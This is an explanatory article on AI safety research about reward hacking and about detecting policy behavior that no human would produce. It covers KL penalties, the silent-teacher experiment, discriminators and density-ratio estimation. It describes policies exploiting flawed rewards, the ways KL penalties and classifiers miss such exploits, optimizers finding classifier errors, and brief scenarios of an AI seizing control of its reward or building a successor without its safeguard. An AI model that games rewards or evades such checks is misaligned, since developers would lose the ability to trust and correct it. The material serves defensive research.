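# Detecting optimized behavior that no human would produce: discriminators, reference ensembles and adversarial imitation

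## Why can behavior look likely to a model of humans when no human would do it?

Detecting optimized behavior means distinguishing what a person might plausibly have done from what an AI system does only because its training rewarded it. The problem arises mostly in reinforcement learning, where the system produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, a rule that gives each possible output or action a probability. A language model is a policy in this sense. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses, and training as the search for the map with the highest expected reward.

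Rewards are rarely exactly what their designers want. Often the reward is the score from a model trained on human ratings, and that model makes mistakes. A policy that learns to exploit these mistakes scores well while doing the intended task badly, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual precaution is to keep the policy close to a reference model that predicts human behavior. For a language model, the reference is usually the same network before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate text and perhaps some demonstrations.

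### The KL penalty

The precaution takes the form of a penalty in the training objective. In the standard version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where ρ is the reference model and β sets how much the penalty counts. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, taken over the outputs y that the policy itself produces:

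KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference would give one time in 100, its divergence from the reference is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the reference would give that answer one time in 22,000, the divergence is 10 nats. Training software usually estimates the divergence token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), using the difference between the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities.

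KL divergence has a decent safety argument over other measures. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that an output impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. They also proved that total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, does much worse. Under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

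Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every cutting-edge language model had such a penalty, but practice has since divided. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that some researchers favor dropping it to let the model explore and to save memory. According to *Learn from the Gap* (2026), many recent projects leave it out because clipping, a cap on how far one update can move the policy, already restrains training. Huang and colleagues still describe the penalty as widely used. Without it, little besides the policy's starting point keeps it close to human behavior, so the weaknesses described below are found even in the more careful practice of training with the penalty.

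The penalty's effect on a fully trained policy has an exact form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

ρ(y) · exp(reward(y) / β)

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose β is 0.1 and some output X earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. Training then multiplies the odds of X by e^10, about 22,000. If the reference model gave X a probability of 1 in 22,000, the trained policy produces it about half the time. If the reference probability were exactly zero, it would stay at zero. The trained policy's behavior therefore depends heavily on whether the reference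 model's very small probabilities are right.

### A close fit can hide a large error

The human distribution gives the true probability that the humans in question would produce each output. Researchers know it only through samples. Suppose a situation has two possible outcomes, X and not-X. The human never does X, but the reference model and the policy each give X a probability of 1%.

The reference is very good by the usual standard, since KL(human ‖ reference) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. The policy matches the reference exactly, so the penalty is zero. But KL(policy ‖ human) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something that has zero probability under the human, which puts a zero in the denominator of the log-ratio. Cohen and colleagues state the general fact in their Proposition 1, which says that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distance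 does obey it, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third must be within two miles of each other. Under KL divergence, the policy and the human can both be arbitrarily close to the reference and still be infinitely far apart.

A predictor learns by minimizing KL(human ‖ reference), which averages over things humans did. Putting probability on things nobody does raises this loss only by leaving less probability for real behavior. The penalty, KL(policy ‖ reference), averages over what the policy does, and a policy trained to maximize reward may do exactly the things to which the predictor gives too much probability. This can matter even if humans occasionally do those things. Suppose people do X once in a billion times, the reference gives X a probability of 1%, and the policy always does X. The policy's divergence is then 4.6 nats from the reference and 20.7 nats from the human distribution,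 so a penalty limit of 5 nats would allow it.

With only two outcomes, more data corrects the error quickly. After 300 human samples without a single X, the evidence favors "never" over "one time in a hundred" by about 20 to 1. Language has far too many possible outputs for that. Almost any given paragraph has never occurred in the training data, and the model must still give it some probability. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared language models with a known target distribution, sequence by sequence, and found that the models gave too little probability to rare but well-formed sequences and too much to ill-formed ones. Current models fit text far better, but a model that fits better on average can still make the same kind of error where data are sparse.

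### Why a careful learner cannot rule out simple behavior

Cohen and colleagues argue that errors of this kind would persist even as learners improve. To make the case, they assume an extremely careful learner.

That learner is a Bayesian imitator. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the human demonstrator, each a program that predicts the next action from everything before it. It gives each program a prior weight, adjusts the weights according to how well the programs predict, and forecasts with the weighted average of their predictions. The theorem uses the version called Solomonoff induction, in which the list covers every computable way of predicting and a program's prior weight halves with each extra bit of length. The imitator observes trusted humans for k steps, then serves as the reference model for a policy that maximizes a utility function, such as the sum of its rewards.

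Cohen and colleagues define an event E as a set of histories, such as those after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. For any program on the imitator's list, there is a second program that copies it exactly until E first occurs, and from then on searches for high-utility actions and takes them. The second program is longer only by the code that recognizes E, specifies the utility function and sets a target for the search, plus a fixed overhead for the search itself. If this extra length is Δ bits, the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ of the first program's weight. That ratio is unchanged when E first occurs, because the two programs have made identical predictions until then.

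The same construction works for every program on the list. So when E occurs, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's weight is on programs that predict the human will now start maximizing utility. If the policy then does so, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability the policy gives it. The KL divergence over the whole remaining lifetime is therefore at most Δ bits, or about 0.7Δ nats. For example, if Δ is 20, the minimum share is about one in a million and the divergence is at most about 14 nats, whether the policy runs for an hour or for ten years. Before E, the policy can copy the reference, which adds no divergence.

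Theorem 1 states this in general form. For any utility function, any unprecedented event E and any target value below the best attainable, some policy beats the target while keeping its KL cost within a limit set by the combined length of the descriptions of the function, event and target. This limit does not depend on what the human would actually do after E.

The result depends on Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues treat it as the ideal of careful and open-minded prediction, and cite the view that neural networks generalize well because they share some of its preference for short programs. The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists, but the optimizer still has to be good enough to find it or another like it. The theorem also doesn't show that high utility is harmful. Cohen and colleagues support that claim with separate arguments that a reward that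 leaves out things people care about tends to produce bad outcomes near its maximum, and that a sufficiently capable system might get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the reward itself.

The overhead is the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, which Cohen and colleagues call small. It is small for a program, but 300 bits of code is about 200 nats, which is fairly large for a KL limit. The theorem therefore does not predict trouble at 10 or 20 nats. It seems to matter most over long deployments, where an allowance of one nat per response adds up to 10,000 nats after 10,000 responses, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

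The bound does not depend on k, the amount of human data, so more data helps only by making simple events no longer unprecedented. Proposition 2 describes how slowly this works. Over time, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. The events used in the proof are the arrivals of particular time steps. Some enormous numbers, such as a one followed by a million zeros, have very short descriptions, so there is always a future time step that is simple to describe. That time step may be extremely far off, which makes the proof weaker as a practical warning than it sounds. The paper's comparison with self-driving cars is better practical evidence, because their developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

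### The silent teacher

Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment using a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model trained without reinforcement learning, wrote the student's lines. The policy wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral was also its reference model. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. The conversation stopped at 256 tokens. The policy was only a single trainable layer that took in Mixtral's internal activations and adjusted its next-token probabilities.

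The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not get it to work. Once the policy found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that kept the policy from learning anything. So they built a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy's architecture. The budget rose gradually from zero over the first half of the 6 million training steps. They trained three policies with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, then discarded one of the four because it learned to collect much less reward than the others. Discarding it is defensible in a study of what well-optimized policies do, but it leaves three runs per budget.

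With 20 nats, the policies learned to leave the teacher's turns blank. The student's replies were then blank too, and the classifier scored each one as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few blank turns accounted for most of the nats used. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence because the transcript already showed a pattern of it. The policies also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies, and so more rewards, into 256 tokens. With 10 nats, a policy could not change the spacing or force silence every time, but it used nearly all of them to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

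The researchers then doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens, kept the total budget fixed and trained further. Blank turns became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10, although the budget per token had halved. We would expect this if most of the budget that blank turns use goes to a one-time switch.

If a policy always shows some behavior and is 10 nats from the reference, that behavior has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference, since e^10 is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from the human distribution, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the reference.

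The conclusion is likely right, but it rests on a guess about frequencies rather than a count. Web text presumably contains some broken transcripts with blank turns, which would raise the true figure. The threshold also falls sharply if the policy shows the behavior only some of the time. If it does so in half its conversations, a divergence of 10 nats is compatible with a human rate as low as one in two billion.

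The researchers also had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of transcripts and judge which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Pair of teachers | First one wins as better | First one wins as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | 88.7% (±3.6) | 96.0% (±2.2) |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | 84.7% (±4.1) | 71.0% (±5.1) |
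| The 10-nat policy against the 20-nat policy | 82.3% (±4.3) | 85.7% (±4.0) |

The less optimized teacher won every comparison. However, the judge is a dated model, and the harm, a teacher who comes across as condescending, is trivial. Cohen and colleagues also caution that silence, though simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, is not simple because it is optimal, so the experiment does not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. It does show that a trained policy can steer a real language model into simple, unhuman behavior, and that staying there incurs little penalty.

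### Replies and later evidence

Cohen and colleagues published *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. Commenters on a post with the same title on the forum LessWrong mostly questioned the goal. One objected that such a plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Curing malaria might well take steps that no human would have thought of, and a rule against unhuman behavior would block those too. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, and offer a way to get decently superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible.

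Another reader compared this to adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases, an optimizer raises a flawed score as far as it can while staying within a small permitted distance. The reader also suggested applying the penalty at several scales, to a summary of the output as well as to its tokens, since strange outputs might have strange summaries. That seems worth trying, though a summarizer is another model with its own errors.

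Recent experiments suggest that the penalty is hard to set at a useful strength. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a weaker judge model's scores, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the hacking rate under one prompt reached 49.8% without any penalty. A sufficiently heavy KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but it also kept the model's accuracy within 3 points of its level before training, which removed most of the benefit of training. The tasks and rewards differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither experiment measured how human the outputs were.

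Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this tradeoff. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy must be weak for the policy to get near the highest reward, but a weak penalty permits large deviations. They recommend periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy, which makes learning more efficient in their analysis. After the first reset, though, the penalty measures distance from an earlier policy instead of from a model of human behavior.

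*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the most direct sequel, uses the theorem's reasoning as a safeguard. It describes an agent whose model of the world allows for a huge loss, −L, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. When something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent cannot rule out from experience that the huge loss starts now, for the same reason that the imitator could not rule out the switching programs. The agent's predicted value drops, and a trusted mentor takes over.

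Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimizing never causes a given simple event before a mentor does, provided L is large enough. The required L doubles with each additional bit of the event's complexity. The agent is uncomputable, and no experiments exist yet. It also avoids harmless novelty as well as harmful novelty, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the safeguard.

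### Three proposed additions

Other proposals keep a model of human behavior and add a check. One trains a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish human outputs from the policy's, and penalizes the outputs it can distinguish. Another uses a reference ensemble, a set of several models of human behavior, and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Cohen and colleagues favor a similar remedy, a pessimistic imitator that requests help when its hypotheses disagree. Adversarial imitation retrains the discriminator throughout training on the policy's latest outputs, and rewards the policy for outputs that the discriminator classifies as human.

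Any of these might work against a policy that occasionally behaves oddly. A strong optimizer is a harder test. It is a search or training process that can find rare high-scoring outputs, including those that score well only because the judge makes an error. If a judge errs on one output in a billion, a million random samples will almost certainly miss the error, but a strong optimizer may still find it. The silent-teacher policy, with its one trainable layer, was weak by this standard. The optimizer in Cohen and colleagues' formal work is at the opposite extreme. It is a program whose expected utility approaches the best attainable as its computing time grows.

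## What does a classifier that separates human from policy outputs measure?

To train a discriminator, researchers collect human and policy outputs for the same prompts, label each output with its source, and fit a classifier to predict the label. Given an output y, the classifier returns D(y), which estimates the probability that a human produced y. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces every output being scored, so the source is already known. D(y) is still useful because it depends on how often people and the policy each produce y.

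### The ideal discriminator

Let h(y) be the probability of y under the human distribution and p(y) its probability under the policy, and suppose that half of the training examples come from each. The standard training objective scores the classifier at log D(y) for a human example and log(1 − D(y)) for a policy example. On average, an output y therefore contributes an amount proportional to

h(y) · log D(y) + p(y) · log(1 − D(y))

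An ideal classifier can take the best value of D for every output separately. The slope of this expression in D is h(y)/D(y) − p(y)/(1 − D(y)), which is zero when

D(y) = h(y) / (h(y) + p(y))

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) presented this result and introduced the practice of training a generator and a discriminator against each other. If people give an answer 3% of the time and the policy gives it 1% of the time, the ideal D is 0.75. If both give it equally often, the ideal D is 0.5, whether the answer is common or rare.

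The odds that a human produced y are D/(1 − D). With the ideal D the shared denominator cancels, which leaves h(y)/p(y), so

log [D(y) / (1 − D(y))] = log [h(y) / p(y)]

A neural classifier normally computes these log-odds just before it converts them to a probability. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) uses the same identity to train imitators in simulated control tasks and simple video games. Statisticians call h/p a density ratio, and learning it from samples is called density-ratio estimation.

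The average of log [p(y)/h(y)] over the policy's own outputs is KL(policy ‖ human). The KL penalty does not measure this divergence, which can be huge even when the penalty is small. An ideal discriminator would measure it without relying on a model of human behavior.

The classifier's odds need correcting when the two classes differ in size. If the training set has nine policy outputs for every human one, the odds for "human" come out nine times too low, an error of 2.2 nats. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies density ratios to a verifier's scores for an AI agent's steps, corrects for this by multiplying the odds by an estimate of the class ratio.

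### Accuracy and total variation

The most accurate classifier assigns each output to whichever source produces it more often. With balanced classes, its errors on y then make up ½ · min(h(y), p(y)) of all cases. Summed over outputs, the minimum is the overlap between the two distributions, and the overlap equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |h(y) − p(y)|. Therefore

best accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV(human, policy)

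Suppose people answer a question with "yes" 70% of the time and the policy 40% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.3, and the best classifier, which guesses "human" after every yes and "policy" after every no, is right 65% of the time. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives the formula relating TV to the best possible accuracy for detectors of AI-written text, and stresses that no algorithm can exceed that accuracy because the text lacks the information needed to do so. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) proves the same relation for text models compared with a reference distribution.

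Accuracy is an average over outputs, so a serious difference can barely affect it if it is rare. If a policy copies people exactly, except that one output in 1,000 is something no human would produce, then TV is 0.001 and the best possible accuracy is 50.05%, even though the ideal D for the inhuman output is 0.

High accuracy is also hard to interpret. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found that classifiers could separate human text from AI text almost perfectly, even for single sentences, when the training and test data came from the same sources. That puts TV close to 1 even for ordinary language models that nobody has trained to exploit a flawed reward. Most of the difference is presumably harmless style. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train language models against a discriminator and warn that it can pick up any statistical difference,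 including verbosity, word choice and formatting. For stories, they gave the discriminator a compressed description of each text instead of the text itself. D then measures a probability ratio for the description, so it ignores quirks of wording and anything else the description omits.

The result also depends on whose behavior counts as human. Schnell points out that schoolchildren, novelists and scientists writing in a second language do not share one distribution. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Those detectors are now old, and Schnell also describes a later detector, built for one standardized exam, that showed no such bias. A discriminator compares the policy with the people in its training sample, so it may give low scores to behavior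 that is normal among other people.

### How the score differs from a reference likelihood

A reference model and a discriminator both learn about human behavior from samples, but the reference model learns from human samples alone. It can assign a probability to any output, including one that no policy has produced, and that probability does not change when the policy changes.

A discriminator needs policy samples as well as human ones, but training on them gives it an advantage over a reference model. The reference model's training hardly penalizes probability placed on things nobody does, while half of the discriminator's loss comes from policy outputs. If the policy has settled on a strange behavior, the training set contains many examples of it, and classifying them as human produces a large loss. The discriminator also has an easier task, because it only has to find features that are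 more common in one set than in the other and doesn't have to estimate the probability of a whole text.

This advantage applies only to behavior that has already appeared. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined for outputs that neither source produces. In practice a network still returns a number for them, but the training data do little to determine it. Ren and colleagues similarly observe that many detectors can perfectly separate human text from the AI text in the training set and still disagree about AI text of another kind.

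### A worked example

In this example, a teacher either speaks or says nothing, as in the silent-teacher experiment. The probabilities below are invented, but the sample size is realistic, since Damani and colleagues had 25,000 human stories for training.

| Source | Probability of silence | Silences expected in 25,000 samples | Log-ratio of the policy's probability to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
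| Humans | 0.000001 | 0.025 | 13.7 nats |
| Reference model | 0.00005 | 1.25 | 9.8 nats |
| Policy | 0.9 | 22,500 | 0 |

The reference model makes silence 50 times as likely as it is among humans, so using it in place of the human distribution understates the policy's log-ratio on silence by 3.9 nats. If the policy and the reference both match humans whenever they speak, the policy's KL divergence is 8.6 nats from the reference and 12.1 nats from humans.

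The ideal discriminator gives silence a score of

D = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.9)

or about one in a million. Its log-odds are −13.7 nats, which recovers the full human ratio. The score depends on the policy, however. At the start of reinforcement learning the policy is usually a copy of the reference model and falls silent once in 20,000 outputs. The ideal D for silence is then about 0.02, and 25,000 policy samples would contain only one or two silences from which to learn it.

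A real discriminator trained after the policy has gone quiet sees about 22,500 silences from the policy and, with 97.5% probability, none from humans. Any competent classifier will learn that silence indicates the policy, but the data are much less informative about how strongly. If people were silent at the reference model's rate, 25,000 human samples would still contain no silence 29% of the time. A standard 95% confidence limit only establishes that the human rate is below about 1.2 in 10,000, which puts the log-ratio at 8.9 nats or more. This lower bound is below the 9.8 nats that the reference model already gives, so these samples cannot show that the reference model is wrong.

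The training objective does not determine the ratio for silence either. With no human silences in the data, the loss keeps falling as D for silence approaches zero and the log-odds approach minus infinity. The value the network reaches depends on its architecture, how long training lasts, how strongly training discourages extreme outputs, and what the network has learned from similar cases such as very short replies. People who seldom give one-word answers presumably give blank ones even less often, and a network that generalizes well could learn something like that. Even then, the size of the ratio comes from generalization, as the reference model's probability did.

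*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such estimates across the sciences, distinguishes thin overlap from no overlap. With thin overlap, the ratio exists and more data will eventually reveal it. With no overlap, there is no finite ratio, and a fitted model returns "extrapolation rather than estimation". In 25,000 samples, a person who is silent once in a million times (thin overlap) will usually look the same as a person who is never silent (no overlap).

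### A limit on every method

No method could guarantee a much better answer from the same samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider a method that is given the policy's exact probabilities and N human samples, and must report a lower bound on KL(policy ‖ human) that holds with 99% confidence for any human distribution. They proved that the reported bound is at most log N in at least 96% of cases. For 25,000 samples, log N is 10.1 nats, while the true divergence in the example is 12.1. Certifying 12.1 nats would take at least 180,000 human samples.

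The proof compares the real human population with an imaginary one in which each output has a 1 in N chance of coming from the policy. No output can be more than N times as likely under the policy as in this imaginary population, so the policy's divergence from it is at most log N. But at least a quarter of the time, N samples from the imaginary population include none of the policy's outputs and look exactly like samples from the real one. A method that is reliable for the imaginary population therefore cannot often report more than log N for the real one. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version of the proof with the same limit for methods that, like a discriminator, have only samples from both distributions.

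These theorems rule out guarantees that make no assumptions about human behavior, but not good estimates. McAllester and Stratos say that estimators without such guarantees might still be useful. However, someone relying on a larger number needs a reason to trust how the classifier generalizes.

### When two distributions barely overlap

Estimates of the density ratio often fail well before they reach any theoretical limit. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while its estimate of the ratio is poor. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) named this the density-chasm problem. In its experiments, estimates usually became unreliable once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats.

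The silence example shows why. Suppose the classifier initially gives silence a D of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.00006, the value implied by the reference model's probability, reduces the expected loss by 0.62 nats per pair of examples, one human and one from the policy. Lowering it further to the ideal value of 0.000001 changes the log-ratio by 3.9 nats but reduces the loss by only another 0.000045 nats, which chance variation in the sample can easily outweigh.

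Rhodes and colleagues isolated the effect in a problem with no other source of difficulty. They used a classifier to compare two bell curves, one a millionth as wide as the other. The classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the correct ratio exactly. They searched over the parameter directly, which ruled out optimizer failure. With 10,000 samples, the best-scoring parameter was still far from the correct one, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The divergence between the two curves is about 13 nats, close to that of the silence example, so 20 nats is better treated as a rough warning than as a safe limit.

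Longer outputs make the problem worse. A policy that differs from people by an average of 0.1 nats per token is 50 nats away after 500 tokens. Chen and colleagues also show that the average squared ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps when the steps are independent. An average of 1.1 for one step becomes about 14,000 after 100 steps, so a few extreme sequences dominate any estimate. Schnell notes that extra text never hurts the best possible classifier's ability to identify the source. So as a conversation gets longer, the policy tends to become easier to recognize, but its distance from human behavior tends to become harder to measure.

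### Later methods

The remedy that Rhodes and colleagues propose is to divide the gap into smaller ones. They create intermediate datasets m₁, m₂ and so on, each a little closer to the far end, train a classifier on every neighboring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios:

h/p = (h/m₁) · (m₁/m₂) · … · (m_K/p)

The intermediate terms cancel, and each classifier's task is hard enough for it to learn from. In the bell-curve problem, this method did better with 100 samples than the single classifier did with 100,000. In another test with known answers, it stayed accurate up to 80 nats in 320 dimensions, while the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats.

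These impressive gains depend on the classifiers generalizing across datasets, since each one trains on its own pair and must then score outputs unlike those it saw. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this but found no harm from it in their experiments. The method would probably not help much with silence. If each intermediate dataset mixes in a few more policy outputs, the classifier nearest the human end still compares human samples that contain no silence with samples that contain some. None of the datasets in the chain contains the missing information about how often people are silent.

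Later work has mostly refined the same idea. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the separate two-way classifiers with a single multi-class classifier. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that follow a continuous path of intermediate distributions, but avoids the computationally intensive numerical integration that earlier versions needed. It still describes direct comparison as unstable and inaccurate when the distributions overlap only weakly. The method for genetic data in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) may also struggle when the distributions do not overlap. The paper suggests plotting histograms of the estimated log-ratios for samples from each source. If the two histograms do not overlap, the estimates may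 be unreliable.

Another approach is to estimate a bounded quantity. In *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) divide the real data's probability by the average of the real and generated probabilities. The result equals 2D, so it lies between 0 and 2. They trained small networks on 1,000 samples from each of two bell curves and moved the curves apart. At the greatest separation, the bounded ratio gave an almost exact measure of the distance between the curves, while the ordinary ratio gave one that was badly wrong. The drawback for present purposes is that bounding the ratio makes extreme cases hard to tell apart. D values of 0.00006 and 0.000001 are nearly identical on a scale from 0 to 1, although the corresponding ordinary ratios differ by a factor of about 60.

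Chen and colleagues advise using a discriminator's score as a ratio only after separate calibration checks, which compare the score with known frequencies. Such checks are feasible when the data are simple. *E-valuator* trained plain logistic regressions on a few hundred examples, each a short sequence of verifier scores, and the resulting ratios kept false alarms at the intended rate. For whole conversations, checking the silence ratio would require enough human samples to include some silences. At a rate of one in a million, that means several million conversations.

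## Does a discriminator trained once hold up when a policy is optimized against it?

The simplest way to use a discriminator is to freeze it. Developers train it once, on human outputs and outputs from the policy as it stands before reinforcement learning, and add its score to the training objective. The policy then maximizes

average of [reward + α · log D(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where α sets how much the discriminator counts. An output that the classifier confidently attributes to the policy has a D close to zero, so it pays a large penalty. A frozen discriminator is cheap and gives the policy a fixed target, but it has only learned to recognize the policy that existed when training began.

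### What trained classifiers pick up

Commercial detectors of AI-written text are discriminators of this kind, trained on large collections of human and machine writing. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong et al., 2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on text from base models, which have only learned to predict text, and from instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which were trained further to behave as assistants. Each model continued the first sentence of 256 human-written passages, such as news stories and abstracts, and the detectors scored only the continuations.

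GPTZero and Pangram gave continuations by the base version of Llama-3-8B human probabilities of 96.7% and 98.8%, respectively, but gave those by the instruction-tuned version only 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B and when the opening sentence came from AI-written text. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond more to traces of instruction tuning and to the surrounding context than to any constant property of machine writing. Most of the AI text that schools and publishers encounter presumably comes from assistants, so a detector can do well by learning to recognize the style of assistants.

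A detector that accepts nearly everything a base model writes is a poor discriminator if the reference model is itself a base model, as Mixtral was in the silent-teacher experiment. The discriminator is supposed to catch outputs that the reference model wrongly rates as plausible for a human, but this detector is unlikely to catch them because they are also things a base model writes. It would mostly penalize the policy for drifting toward assistant style and away from the reference, which the KL penalty already does. The detector and the KL penalty would then tend to miss the same outputs.

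The measurements do not show that base-model text is indistinguishable from human text. Ren and colleagues found that classifiers do best on the sources they were trained on, so a developer whose reference is a base model should train a discriminator on that model's outputs instead of using an existing detector.

Even with the right training data, the classifier may learn little about the behavior that matters. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used a discriminator's score as the reward for teaching language models to reason from expert solutions. They warn that labeling all expert text positive and all policy text negative teaches the classifier to recognize style instead of good reasoning. They therefore label a policy solution positive if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's,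 so that the policy's style appears in both classes and no longer reveals the label.

They tested the remedy on grade-school math problems with human-written solutions, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. With labels based only on the source, the trained model solved 31% of the problems, and the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18. With the new labels, it solved 56% and the correlation was 0.47. Adding expert solutions with deliberate errors to the negative class raised that correlation to 0.54, and the reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

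However, this remedy makes the classifier less useful for detecting inhuman behavior. Once the policy's correct solutions count as positive, the classifier estimates whether an answer is right instead of estimating the ratio of human to policy probabilities, so a correct solution that no person would write gets a high score.

### Behavior outside text

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained six classifiers to recognize video-game agents that move like people. The players' task was to reach a target on a map about 500 meters long. The researchers trained and validated the classifiers on 100 human runs from four people and tested them on 40 from three others. Two types of reinforcement-learning agent supplied the artificial runs. The classifiers took different inputs, such as the player's positions, video frames or a top-down picture of the path.

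All six learned to separate people from agents, and the best of them agreed closely with human judges on which was which. But predicting which agents the judges would find more human than others remained unsolved. A training penalty has to make those finer distinctions, because the policy can improve gradually only if slightly more human behavior gets a slightly better score.

Human players had to end each recording by hand, so they appeared to stand still for a moment at the end. Devlin and colleagues cut the last one to three seconds before showing the videos to judges, because otherwise a viewer or a classifier could have identified the human runs without knowing anything about how people navigate.

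Later work has mostly measured agents' human-likeness rather than using a classifier to train them. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) concludes from this research and a related study of maze navigation that proficiency alone does not make behavior human-like. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) reached the same conclusion after 19 judges compared agents with human demonstrations. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), 22 judges were close to chance at telling the strongest agents from humans on one task, turning a pen in a hand. But each video came from the best five of an agent's 25 attempts, ranked partly by human-likeness, so the judges did not see a representative sample.

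*Turing Test on Screen* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell the touch movements of agents operating phones from human ones with accuracies such as 98% and 99.5%. Nobody had trained these agents against the classifiers.

### Why search finds a classifier's errors

The formula for a fully trained policy shows how much one error can matter. With the discriminator term included, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

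ρ(y) · D(y)^(α/β) · exp(reward(y) / β)

Suppose α and β are both 0.1, an ordinary output earns no reward and has a D of 0.5, and an exploit earns a reward of 1. If the discriminator correctly gives the exploit a D of one in a million, training lowers the exploit's odds relative to the ordinary output by a factor of about 23. If the discriminator mistakenly gives it a D of 0.5, training raises those odds by a factor of 22,000, just as it would without a discriminator. The policy therefore moves toward the exploits that the discriminator misses.

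Best-of-n sampling shows how easily a search can find such an exploit. It draws n outputs from the reference model, scores each one, and keeps the best. Suppose that one output in 100,000 both fools the classifier and earns an unusually high reward. A test on 10,000 random outputs would include none of these 90% of the time, so the classifier could look flawless. With n = 100,000, the chance of drawing at least one is

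1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

and the search will return it, because it outscores everything else.

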